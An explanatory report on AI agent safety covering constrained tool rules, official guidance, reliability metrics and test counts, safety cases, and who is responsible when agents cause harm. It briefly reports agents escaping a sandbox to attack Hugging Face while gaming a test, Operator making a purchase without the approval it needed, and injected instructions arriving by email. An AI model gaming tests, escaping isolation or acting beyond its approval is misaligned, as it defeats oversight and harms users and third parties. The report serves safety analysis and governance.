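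This check examines a model of the system rather than a deployed product, and only up to a set number of steps. If the bound were ten steps, a leak that needs eleven would go unnoticed. The check is still useful because the calendar leak takes only two calls, one to list events and one to send an email. But it can't guarantee that real software behaves like the description, that the labels are right, or that the analysts thought of every loss. An agent that moves the wrong meeting and tells everyone about it satisfies both rules. The program that would intercept real tool calls was only a plan when the paper appeared, so nobody had measured how often the rules would hinder users.

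### Interfaces designed for agents

The calendar agent's rules work because its three tools have clear boundaries. An agent on an ordinary web page has to navigate a screen designed for people. A screenshot leaves out anything hidden in a closed menu. The page's full code can exceed a million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes). Lù and colleagues estimate that reading pages of that size could make a 20-step task cost about $40 at 2025 prices.

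Lù and colleagues argue that websites should offer an Agentic Web Interface, a standard way for agents to see and use a site. It could let an agent do more than the site's programming interface allows but less than a human visitor can. An access list would keep card details from the agent and require the user's confirmation before anything destructive, such as closing an account. The user could also pause the agent and change the task. Lù and colleagues deliberately provide no prototype, because they think website developers, users and researchers should design the interface together.

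*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, March 2026) proposes building software from "invocable capabilities", small self-contained functions that an agent can call reliably. Each would have an explicit contract that specifies its inputs, outputs, constraints, side effects and ways of failing. Where possible, an agent could also repeat a failed call safely.

Contracts could restore some of the judgement that a human user applied without thinking. In the restaurant booking, the diner would close the tab if the site unexpectedly asked for a deposit. If the booking function had to declare the deposit as a side effect, a program could compare it with the diner's spending limit and stop the agent before it agreed to pay. Safe retries would prevent duplicate bookings after a lost connection. In a plant, the contract could distinguish "the valve is busy, try again"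 from "this command is dangerous, stop". Without that distinction, an agent might treat both as the same failed step.

Both papers are conceptual, and neither tests whether agents cause fewer losses with such interfaces. Wang, Mei and colleagues leave security, misuse and policy enforcement as open problems. Even an agent whose operator hasn't told it to avoid the rules may use the human page because it offers more actions. The limits hold only if the site can recognise agents and send them to their own interface, but some current agents look like ordinary browsers.

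### What official guidance recommends

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering alternatives, including dropping a low-value process. Many firms probably don't follow this advice, since over half of those in VentureBeat's August survey either let agents change live systems with only automated checks or planned to.

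The agencies say companies should give agents little access and autonomy at first, and expand both only as evaluations support it. An agent facing an uncertain case should stop and refer it to a person. The agencies also recommend STPA for analysing agents and a related method, CAST, for investigating incidents.

The agencies recommend that several agents approve decisions with moderate stakes, and that redundant agents check one another's outputs. This looks weaker than their other recommendations, because copies of one model would often approve the same mistake, and different models share more errors than one might hope. For high-stakes decisions, the agencies recommend adding a person's approval.

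CISA and its partners go further in their December 2025 guidance for industrial control systems in places such as power stations, dams and water works. They write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. They would also limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and they prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access to that network.

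In the reactor example, the agent would receive the temperature readings and suggest a setting, and an operator would decide whether to enter it. A malicious instruction hidden in a maintenance note could then produce bad advice but couldn't open a valve by itself. CISA and its partners want operators to check the AI's output against other sources, including their own senses, so the pump that sounds wrong would again count as evidence. Operators also have to keep their manual skills, and the plant's safety procedures should explain how to bypass the AI when it fails. Logs should identify the AI separately from people and ordinary machines.

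Neither document creates a legal duty, and CISA's states that any action under it is voluntary. For the most dangerous equipment, the agencies would mostly leave the safeguard with the person and make sure the person can still carry it out.

### Assurance against usefulness

Every rule that makes an agent safer also removes something it could do. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge this and would give up some autonomy for stronger guarantees. Suppose the calendar agent could send only one fixed message, with blanks for the meeting's name, old time and new time that software filled from the meeting's own record. The message couldn't mention the medical appointment. But the agent couldn't answer Bob when he writes that three o'clock is bad and asks about Thursday, and negotiating by email was one of the reasons for using an agent.

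With enough rules, the agent becomes a fixed program that is slower and more expensive than an ordinary one. Agents are therefore most worth having where mistakes are small or reversible, because the rules can be looser there. Doshi and colleagues treat autonomy as a setting that developers choose for each deployment, and say some safety-critical jobs may call for no agent.

This works less well for a general-purpose assistant, which might book flights and then edit a contract. A sensible rule for one task could block the other. Strict permissions for each task would help, but a person or program would then have to decide which task the agent is doing.

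### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell and colleagues think that one setting, full autonomy, should be off limits. They favour semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

Their argument rests on a review of research and products. They considered 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency, and asked how the benefits and risks for each change as an agent gains autonomy. The results were mixed for some values. For example, a more autonomous agent may save its user more time, but it may also create errors that take longer to fix. For privacy, safety and security, they found that risk rises with autonomy.

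At the lower levels of autonomy, developers control which code an agent can use, so they can block dangerous actions, such as communicating with outsiders. The crucial step is letting an agent write its own code, because that code could let it act in ways no developer foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The case supports keeping a person who can refuse to act, though catching the error also depended on having a second source of information to check.

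Mitchell and colleagues discuss two opposing views. Some writers don't distinguish levels of agent, which would make it impossible to single out the top level. Others support full autonomy because it could help scientists understand human intelligence or make up for human error. Some also expect artificial general intelligence, a system with broad human-level abilities, to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over such a system too. This reply is reasonable, since nobody has shown that the hoped-for benefits require full autonomy. But they don't estimate how much the remaining human control would slow the system down or how many opportunities would be missed.

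The paper's definition is a bigger problem than these objections. Its table of levels puts an agent at the top if it creates and runs new code, which coding agents already do routinely. A ban based on the table would therefore cover some of the most widely used agents. The definition in the text adds "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent confined to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to live systems.

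The narrower reading is easier to defend, and it makes the position depend on safeguards outside the agent. OpenAI intended the agents that attacked Hugging Face to work in isolation, but the agents wrote and ran code that got past that isolation. A developer who tries to build a semi-autonomous agent can therefore end up with a fully autonomous one if the sandbox fails.

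## How can an agent be shown reliable enough for the role?

A Washington Post columnist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator bought some for $31.43 without asking him, although OpenAI's safeguards required his approval. A test that checked only whether eggs had been ordered would have scored this as a success.

Most agent benchmarks give the agent a list of tasks and report the share it completes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this figure hides which tasks an agent will fail and how much damage its failures do.

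Suppose two agents each complete 80% of their tasks. The first always succeeds on the same 80 tasks out of 100, so a company can give the remaining 20 to a person. The second has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task, so the company can't divide the work this way. If each agent attempts every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 80% of tasks and the second on about 33% (0.8⁵). But some benchmarks count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and on those the second agent scores over 99.9% while the first still scores 80%.

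Average success also penalises caution, because an agent that stops and calls its supervisor hasn't completed the task. And an agent can take unsafe steps but still reach the right result. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that release decisions use evidence about the agent's steps as well as its results.

An agent that rarely fails at single steps can still fail often at whole tasks. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, an agent completes a 50-step task about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). This assumes that failures are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. If it repairs half of its failed steps, the figure rises to about 78%. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, warns that better benchmark scores don't by themselves show that developers have solved the problem of compounding failures.

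### Twelve reliability metrics

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton looked at how aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and process control assess reliability. They found four recurring concerns and turned them into twelve metrics for agents.

| Dimension | Metrics | How the researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources | Run the same task several times and compare the runs |
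| Robustness | Tool faults, changed environment, reworded instructions | Divide accuracy under the changed conditions by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Compare the agent's stated confidence with its actual success |
| Safety | Compliance, severity of harm | Find the share of tasks with no broken rule, and rate the violations in the rest |

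Calibration is easy to confuse with discrimination, which is the chance that an agent gave a higher confidence to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its supervisor can't tell from the reported confidence which tasks to check. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The agent that always reports 70% scores 0.79. An agent with the same success rate that reports 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures scores 0.97.

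To measure safety, a language model judges each violation. The worst one in each task gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on its severity. The risk is the share of tasks with a violation multiplied by the average weight across those tasks.

This formula can make very different agents look equal. Suppose one agent commits minor violations in 26 tasks out of 1,000, while another commits minor violations in 18 and severe ones in two. Both have a risk of 0.0065, but most companies would prefer the first agent if a severe violation meant a deleted database. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends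 reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity alongside any average.

### Results for fifteen models

The Princeton team used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service. The team used only 26 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, because the other 24 contained errors. Agents attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The team also reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time, changed data formats, and asked the agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

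The preprint, released in February 2026, covered 14 models. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75% in *New Paper*, their summary of that version. Readers later found a mistake in the preprint's calculation of this metric, so the range is only a rough guide. The final version covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Outcome consistency is still low in all of them. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both.

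The results for individual metrics were uneven:

- Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but to perform them in a different order. In a plant, opening the feed valve before the cooling valve could be the dangerous order.
- Most models coped well with tool faults and changed formats. Rewording the instructions lowered accuracy sharply for several models on GAIA.
- Newer models were better calibrated. On GAIA, however, they were no better at telling which tasks they would fail, and some of the most recent were worse.
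- Recent models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation on τ-bench.
- Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The most important result for supervision is discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates the tasks it got right from those it got wrong. On τ-bench, most models did no better than chance. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want an agent to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, which works only if the agent is more uncertain when it is more likely to fail.

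The researchers used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and tested each with only one harness. Where they could, they also used a setting that keeps random variation low, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. But the main finding doesn't depend on exact scores, so a company still can't assume that a more accurate model will also be more consistent.

One objection is that agents will become reliable anyway as their accuracy approaches 100%. Rabanser and colleagues think this would require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for autonomous, high-stakes work. A straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they doubt that progress will be linear. They expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before, though this is a guess, as they more or less admit.

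The success rate an agent needs depends on how often the role calls for action and on what else can stop a failure. A plant operator gets credit for an alarm response that works 90% of the time, but may face that alarm only once in ten years. An agent running the reactor might take 240 actions an hour, so at a 99.9% success rate it would fail about once every four hours.

### How many tests are enough?

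If an agent handles 300 simulated alarms without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 1%. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 3/*n* on the failure rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
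|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |

Running copies of a software agent in parallel makes large numbers of tests feasible. If a simulated alarm takes ten minutes, 100 copies can work through 30,000 alarms in about two days.

The harder requirement is that the trials be independent. Running each of 26 tasks five times gives 130 trials, and if they were independent and none failed, the failure rate would be below about 2.3%. But if the agent does the same thing each time it sees the same task, the engineer has tested it only 26 times, and the bound is about 11%. A plant therefore needs to test the agent on thousands of different alarms.

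The trials must also resemble the job. In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that engineers can't yet apply this definition to agents in general, because it requires an agreed meaning of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions. A general-purpose agent has none of these, but an agent that only answers reactor alarms comes much closer to having all three.

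Results for hard cases should be reported separately. If an agent correctly handles all 9,900 ordinary alarms and 80 of 100 alarms with a broken sensor, its average is 99.8%, even though it fails one time in five when a sensor is broken. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* advises against averaging stress-test results with ordinary ones and recommends publishing 95% confidence intervals.

None of this helps if the agent games the test, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do. Thirty thousand trials without a failure could then show only that the agent can get a passing score.

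### Why a change to the agent can void the evidence

The calculation assumes that every trial is a draw from the same process, but a new model version is a different process. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), by the same researchers, notes that an update can change an agent's reliability in ways that accuracy doesn't capture, and recommends re-testing at regular intervals.

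Smaller changes matter too. Rewording an instruction lowered some models' accuracy on GAIA. A new tool adds untested commands and sometimes a new source of instructions. If the calendar agent could read incoming mail, for example, anyone who emailed the user could try to give it instructions.

Comparing a new version with the old one saves only some of the testing. Suppose tests have shown that the old version fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, and the new version matches it on 3,000 fresh tasks. The new version could still fail on as many as 1 in 1,000 tasks that the old one handled. A company can avoid repeating the tests by keeping the same version for a year, but it may then miss the developer's security fixes.

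### An equivalent of human reliability analysis

Engineers already estimate error rates for people, whose behaviour also depends on circumstances. In human reliability analysis, an analyst breaks a job into tasks, gives each type of task a basic error probability, and adjusts it for conditions such as time pressure or a poor display. If the basic probability of misreading a gauge is 0.003 and a rushed operator is ten times as likely to misread it, the analyst would use 0.03. If a colleague then checks each reading and misses one error in five, the probability of an uncaught misreading is 0.006.

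An equivalent for agents would need the same components, starting with basic error probabilities for each type of task. "Reading a gauge" may not be a useful category for a language model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends checking whether apparent differences between agents really come from how particular agents handle particular tasks. If they usually do, a general table of error rates would be little use.

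The relevant conditions would include the length of the agent's record, the wording of its instructions, the messages it receives and the contents of its memory. The Workerville experiment suggests that simple multipliers won't work for these conditions. Replacing a neutral supervisor with a harmful one multiplied GPT-5.2's unsafe share by about 2.5 but HY-3's by 1.7, so each model would need its own factors. Adding a third harmful influence lowered the rate of unauthorised disclosure, whereas multiplying the factors would have given a higher rate.

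Analysts might therefore have to test conditions in combination. Ten conditions that are each either present or absent give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in each combination would take about three million trials without a failure.

The chance of recovering from an error is also hard to estimate. A person who misreads a gauge may feel unsure and look again, but the Princeton results give little reason to count on an agent doing so, and a second copy of the model may make the same mistake.

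The biggest obstacle may be that agents' error rates would quickly go out of date, since a developer may replace a model within months. Analysts can reuse old data on human error because people will probably misread gauges in ten years about as often as they do now. For agents, a shared set of tests that companies can rerun on each version would be more useful than a handbook of error rates.

### "Better than a human driver"

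A developer might try to avoid absolute targets by showing only that the machine does less harm overall than the people it replaces. The car industry calls this a positive risk balance. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, accept that it is necessary but argue it isn't enough.

The comparison depends heavily on which human drivers the developer chooses. National averages include drunk drivers, snow and old cars with few safety features. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. Suppose people have one death per billion miles on motorways and five on other roads, with equal mileage on each, for an average of three. Robotaxis that use only motorways and have two deaths per billion miles would have a death rate a third below that average, but twice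 that of people driving on the same roads.

New safety equipment can mask an automated driver's poor performance. If all the automated cars have automatic emergency braking and most older cars don't, the automated fleet may crash less than the older cars even though each automated car becomes more dangerous when its automation is on. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off.

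Early in a robotaxi deployment, nobody can measure its effect on deaths. Koopman and Widen put the US rate at about one death per 74 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 222 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse than that rate. Robotaxi companies were claiming one to three million miles each when Koopman and Widen wrote. At Waymo's 2025 pace of two million miles a week, driving 222 million miles would take more than two years, and updates would keep changing the driving software during that time. Crashes that cause injury or damage are more common, so they provide evidence sooner, but it isn't clear how well they predict deaths.

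An agent can reduce total harm and still be unacceptable because of whom it harms or how. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet of automated cars that halves road deaths, but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. This fleet shifts risk onto vulnerable people. In another of their examples, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining one happens because an automated car rolled through a stop sign. Rolling through the sign is negligent, meaning that it shows less care than an ordinarily prudent person would take. A human driver who ran a stop sign and killed someone couldn't excuse it by pointing to years of safe driving.

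Defenders of net risk reply that it counts everyone whose life the technology saves. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Refusing to deploy it means accepting 900 extra deaths. Nobody can name the people who would have lived, but their deaths matter as much as the pedestrians'. Kalra and Groves, whom Koopman and Widen also cite, popularised the view that a fleet only 10% safer than human drivers should be deployed without waiting for a safer one.

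The reply is strong when the only choices are to deploy the vehicle as it is or not at all, but developers usually have other options. They can stop their cars rolling through stop signs and keep most of the benefit, or keep the cars off certain roads until they have fixed them. The reply also assumes that the saving is real, which early data can't show. The hard case is when nobody can remove the harmful pattern without losing the saving, because people disagree about whether it is right to save some people by putting others in more danger, and better crash data won't settle that disagreement.

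A chemical company that claims its agent is safer than its operators should face similar questions. It might have compared the agent with an exhausted night crew on old equipment. Injuries to workers might have fallen while the danger to people living downwind rose.

### A safety case for an agent

A safety case collects the evidence for one agent in one role. The company claims, for example, that at most one in 10,000 of the agent's commands will take the reactor above its rated pressure, and then has to support that claim.

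Testing the agent alone would take 30,000 clean trials for each new version. A conventional interlock can reduce that number. Suppose the interlock stops 99% of dangerous commands and its failures are independent of the agent's. The company then has to show only that fewer than 1% of the agent's commands are dangerous, because 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. That takes about 300 clean trials. This is probably the most practical way to justify using an agent near dangerous equipment, if the interlock covers the commands an agent might give and not just those its designers expected from an operator.

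The case should contain at least:

- the exact configuration, including the model version, instructions, tools, permissions and memory;
- the role, its operating conditions, and what keeps the agent within them;
- the hazards and the ways the agent's commands could cause them;
- the limits that work without the agent's cooperation, with test results for each;
- the agent's failure rates, with upper bounds and separate results for hard cases;
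- reasons to believe that the backups, including any supervisor, won't fail along with the agent;
- the changes and events that suspend approval.

Robotics has some working examples. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a drone that inspects underground mines, where it has no GPS and may lose its signal. The project focused on one fallback, in which the drone retraces its path and lands safely. The team analysed the hazards, derived safety requirements, checked for failures that depend on one another, and tested the drone in a laboratory and a simulator. In another project, on a robot that grasps space debris, hardware tests exposed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation. A company that tests its reactor agent on simulated alarms therefore also needs evidence that the simulator is realistic.

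To keep the case current, the company has to compare the case's assumptions with what happens in use, which it can check directly in the interlock's log. If the interlock blocks 60 of the agent's 2,000 commands in a month, at least 3% were dangerous, which is more than the 1% the case allows. The company should then take the agent out of service, even if nobody has been hurt. It should also do so after any configuration change, until someone has repeated the tests that the change affects. Researchers at Princeton University also suggest studying early signs of failure, such as a change in how often an agent calls its tools.

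Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could tune agents to score well on reliability metrics without fixing the underlying failures, and that companies could use good scores to justify deploying too soon. Someone outside the team that wants to deploy the agent should therefore look for hazards the case leaves out and have the authority to keep the agent in testing.

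## Who is responsible when no person operated the system?

A safety case can justify deploying an agent, but if the agent injures somebody, someone still has to answer for it. When a person operated the system, people usually looked to that person first. Without an operator, the meaning of "responsible" matters more, because someone can be responsible for an accident in one sense but not in another.

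Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate four senses, which they adapt from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart:

- Role responsibility means having the tasks and duties that come with a position.
- Causal responsibility means being a cause of what happened, though not necessarily the only or main one.
- Legal liability means being open to punishment or to a claim for compensation.
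- Moral responsibility means having brought something about by choice. People who also fell short of a duty or a standard of care deserve blame.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the official account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

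The software had been driving for about 19 minutes and was doing 45 mph. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. Only 1.2 seconds before impact did it determine that a collision was imminent, too late to avoid it within the limits of its braking system. Uber had designed the software not to use emergency braking just to soften a crash, so it relied on the safety driver to act. The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up about one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

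The safety driver's role was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Porter and colleagues ask whether such a duty is clear, suits the context, is achievable with the support available, and doesn't conflict with the person's other duties. The driver's duty was clear, and the NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But the NTSB called long distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation, and Uber had a duty to manage that risk. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut the number of safety drivers per car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and its self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Uber could review recordings of its drivers but rarely did.

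Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. In Tempe, the set includes Herzberg's crossing, the software's failure to predict her path, the lack of emergency braking and the driver's distraction. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking during testing. Both software and a pedestrian can be causes in this sense. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

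This test doesn't rank the causes, but the NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor safety practices, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. However, the NTSB doesn't assign fault, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Investigators have good reason to separate cause from blame. NHS England, for example, advises people investigating patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because readers associate it with blame.

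The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She alone carried criminal liability because prosecutors didn't charge Uber's unit, but their decision doesn't show that Uber met its duties. A crime usually requires a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as recklessness, whereas a civil claim for negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and the duty was meant to prevent.

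Porter and colleagues consider a person morally responsible for an outcome if that person helped cause it, could practically have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen it. The driver met all three conditions when she chose to watch a show. People at Uber probably met them too, since they decided to remove the second driver and switch off the factory braking even though they expected the system to fail sometimes. Their responsibility doesn't reduce hers, because moral responsibility isn't a fixed quantity shared among people. The software isn't morally responsible, since it couldn't choose to act otherwise.

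### Matthias's responsibility gap

In Tempe there were people to blame. In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would cause harms for which nobody could justly take the blame. His argument has six steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
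2. Somebody controls an ordinary machine. The manual specifies how it behaves, so operators accept responsibility for the results by using it as directed. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is.
3. The programmer of a learning machine can't fully inspect or predict its behaviour, which comes increasingly from its surroundings.
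4. A machine that learns by trial and error during use will inevitably make mistakes, so these aren't just defects that better engineering could remove.
5. People often can't supervise the machine, because it is faster, has better information, or would need an expert whom nobody can afford.
6. Society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the work.

A lift that learns from a building's traffic might leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour and make her miss an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, and nobody in the building told the lift to do it. Matthias concludes that society must find a way to deal with this gap in responsibility to avoid blaming people unjustly.

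Steps 3 and 5 describe today's agents well. Step 4 fits less well, because the language model inside an agent usually stays the same while the agent works, although the agent's stored notes may change. Step 6 is the weakest, because a diner can book her own table and a chemical company can keep its operators.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies the argument to criminal law. Suppose a user gives an agent a lawful goal, and the agent pursues it by hiring someone online for an errand that is part of a crime. The user didn't intend the crime, the hired person didn't know about it, and software can't have a guilty mind.

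### How much of the gap remains?

A person can be responsible for the risk of using a machine without being able to predict exactly what it will do. Uber's managers couldn't have known that the software would misclassify Herzberg that night, but they could foresee that an unfinished system would sometimes fail near a pedestrian. Matthias rejects this kind of statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee against errors, but that sets the standard for control too high. A company that puts an agent in charge of a reactor, knowing that one command in 10,000 may be dangerous, has made a choice that others can ask it to justify. Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky machine without proper warnings.

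The company that chose to deploy the agent isn't always to blame, though. If the company tested the agent properly, warned the people at risk and had good reasons to use it, an injury may be nobody's fault. Matthias gives the example of a remotely controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm, where society blames no one and shares the cost.

Someone can still agree in advance to bear the cost of an accident that was nobody's fault. Employers are already liable for many wrongs their employees commit at work, even though they don't control each act. A company could accept the same responsibility for its agent. This seems fair if the company chose to use the agent, profits from it and can buy insurance. It is less fair to drivers who must agree, when they switch on a self-driving mode, to take over immediately whenever the car alerts them. Porter and colleagues point out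 that drivers often don't have enough time to do this. Agreeing in advance also works better for compensation than for blame, since promising to pay for an injury doesn't make anyone guilty of it.

Other gaps arise because nobody assigned a duty. In their hazard analysis of a coding agent, Carlucci and colleagues found published policies that described pausing or restricting a system without saying who should do it. If an agent then causes harm because nobody paused it, the cause is poor organisation rather than the opacity of machine learning. This explanation probably covers many present-day failures, and engineers can assign the missing duties before an accident. That leaves unforeseeable harm done by well-run agents. Its victims may need compensation, but it isn't obvious that they also need someone to blame.

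### The problem of many hands

Responsibility can also be hard to assign when several parties could each have prevented the harm. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have bought the supplies herself, and the airline could have insisted on a person's consent.

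This is the problem of many hands, in which so many people influence an outcome that it is hard to fairly hold any one of them responsible. Better records and clearer duties help, but they can't let anyone foresee an unforeseeable act.

Porter and colleagues describe a larger invented case, in which a crewless cargo ship collides with a crewed one and kills several sailors. The crewless ship had lost its link to the remote operator on shore, and its collision-avoidance system couldn't identify the other vessel because rain and salt had degraded the camera images. They assume six parties had relevant legal duties: the communications provider, the remote operator, the shipowner, the shipbuilder, the sensor maker and the developer of the collision-avoidance system. Tracing the system's failure to a particular decision could be extremely complicated, so a claimant may prefer to sue over the dirty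 cameras. The party whose fault is easiest to prove may then have to pay, even if another party was more at fault.

### The moral crumple zone

People often find it easiest to blame whoever was nearest. M. C. Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Someone who absorbs legal liability in this way is a "liability sink". Porter and colleagues worry that a patient may sue a doctor who follows an AI system's wrong recommendation, even though the system was at fault. One study they cite proposes that, until product liability law changes, hospitals use only tools that present information without recommending a treatment.

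The cargo ship's remote operator, for example, saw the danger but lost the link before sending a command, so it would be unfair to blame them for not steering the ship away. They might still be responsible for something else, such as failing to warn the other crew by radio.

The Tempe driver is a less clear example, because she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. The complaint on her behalf is that nobody else faced criminal punishment, not that she was innocent. A better example is a driver who was watching properly but couldn't tell that the car had misjudged a pedestrian until 1.2 seconds before impact.

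### Giving every duty a holder

A designer who writes "the operator will intervene" may be creating a moral crumple zone. To avoid this, a company should assign each of the user's former safety duties to a named holder before deployment. The holder needs the authority, information and time to perform the duty.

Suppose a chemical company (the principal) hires an automation contractor (the deployer) to install agents on three reactors. An AI company (the developer) supplies the model, and one operator (the supervisor) watches all three reactors at night. The table lists the duties that the previous operators had. EMPTY marks the party that should take on a duty nobody holds, and DOUBLE marks a duty that two parties hold.

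| Duty | Developer | Deployer | Principal | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alarms | – | – | – | Holds |
| Notice trouble that no sensor records, such as a noisy pump | – | – | EMPTY | – |
| Question an order that looks dangerous | – | – | – | EMPTY |
| Admit to being unfit for a task | Holds | – | – | – |
| Stay within the conditions they trained for | – | DOUBLE | DOUBLE | – |
| Keep their skills up to date | – | EMPTY | – | – |
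| Stop and leave the reactor safe | – | DOUBLE | – | DOUBLE |
| Warn people living downwind | – | – | Holds | – |

Nobody walks past the pumps any more, so the chemical company has to send someone on rounds or install microphones. Production planners send their orders straight to the agents, so the supervisor can question an order only if she sees it before an agent acts on it and has the right to refuse it. Keeping an agent's skills up to date requires re-testing it after every model update, but the contractor is paid only for the installation.

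The duties assigned to two parties are less safe than they look. The contractor expects the chemical company to make only products that the tests covered, and the company expects the contractor's software to block any others. When an agent has to be stopped, the contractor might cancel its credentials while the supervisor is using it to reduce the feed. Shavit and colleagues sensibly suggest that more than one party should be able to shut an agent down. However, only one should have the duty to act first. This could be the supervisor, with the contractor stepping in if she hasn't responded within two minutes.

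A cell marked "Holds" can also be wrong. Suppose an alarm takes ten minutes to deal with and a reactor becomes dangerous after 15. The supervisor can handle one alarm, but if two sound together, she will finish the second five minutes too late. This could realistically happen, because the agents run on the same model. She has the authority and the information but not the time. Unless the company adds staff or an automatic trip, putting her in that cell mainly determines whom people will blame. Where the table lists a company as "the principal", it should instead name a post, such as the duty manager, and a deputy, because a particular person has to be available to telephone the neighbours, even at night.

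### From OpenAI's 2023 proposal to current ones

Shavit and colleagues tried to define baseline duties for agents in general. They wanted society to agree on what a careful developer, deployer and user would do, so that after an accident people could see who had fallen short. They also wanted at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. They proposed seven practices:

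- testing whether the agent suits the task;
- limiting its actions and requiring approval for some;
- giving it cautious default behaviour;
- making its activity visible to the user;
- monitoring it automatically;
- making it traceable to a person;
- making sure someone can always stop it.

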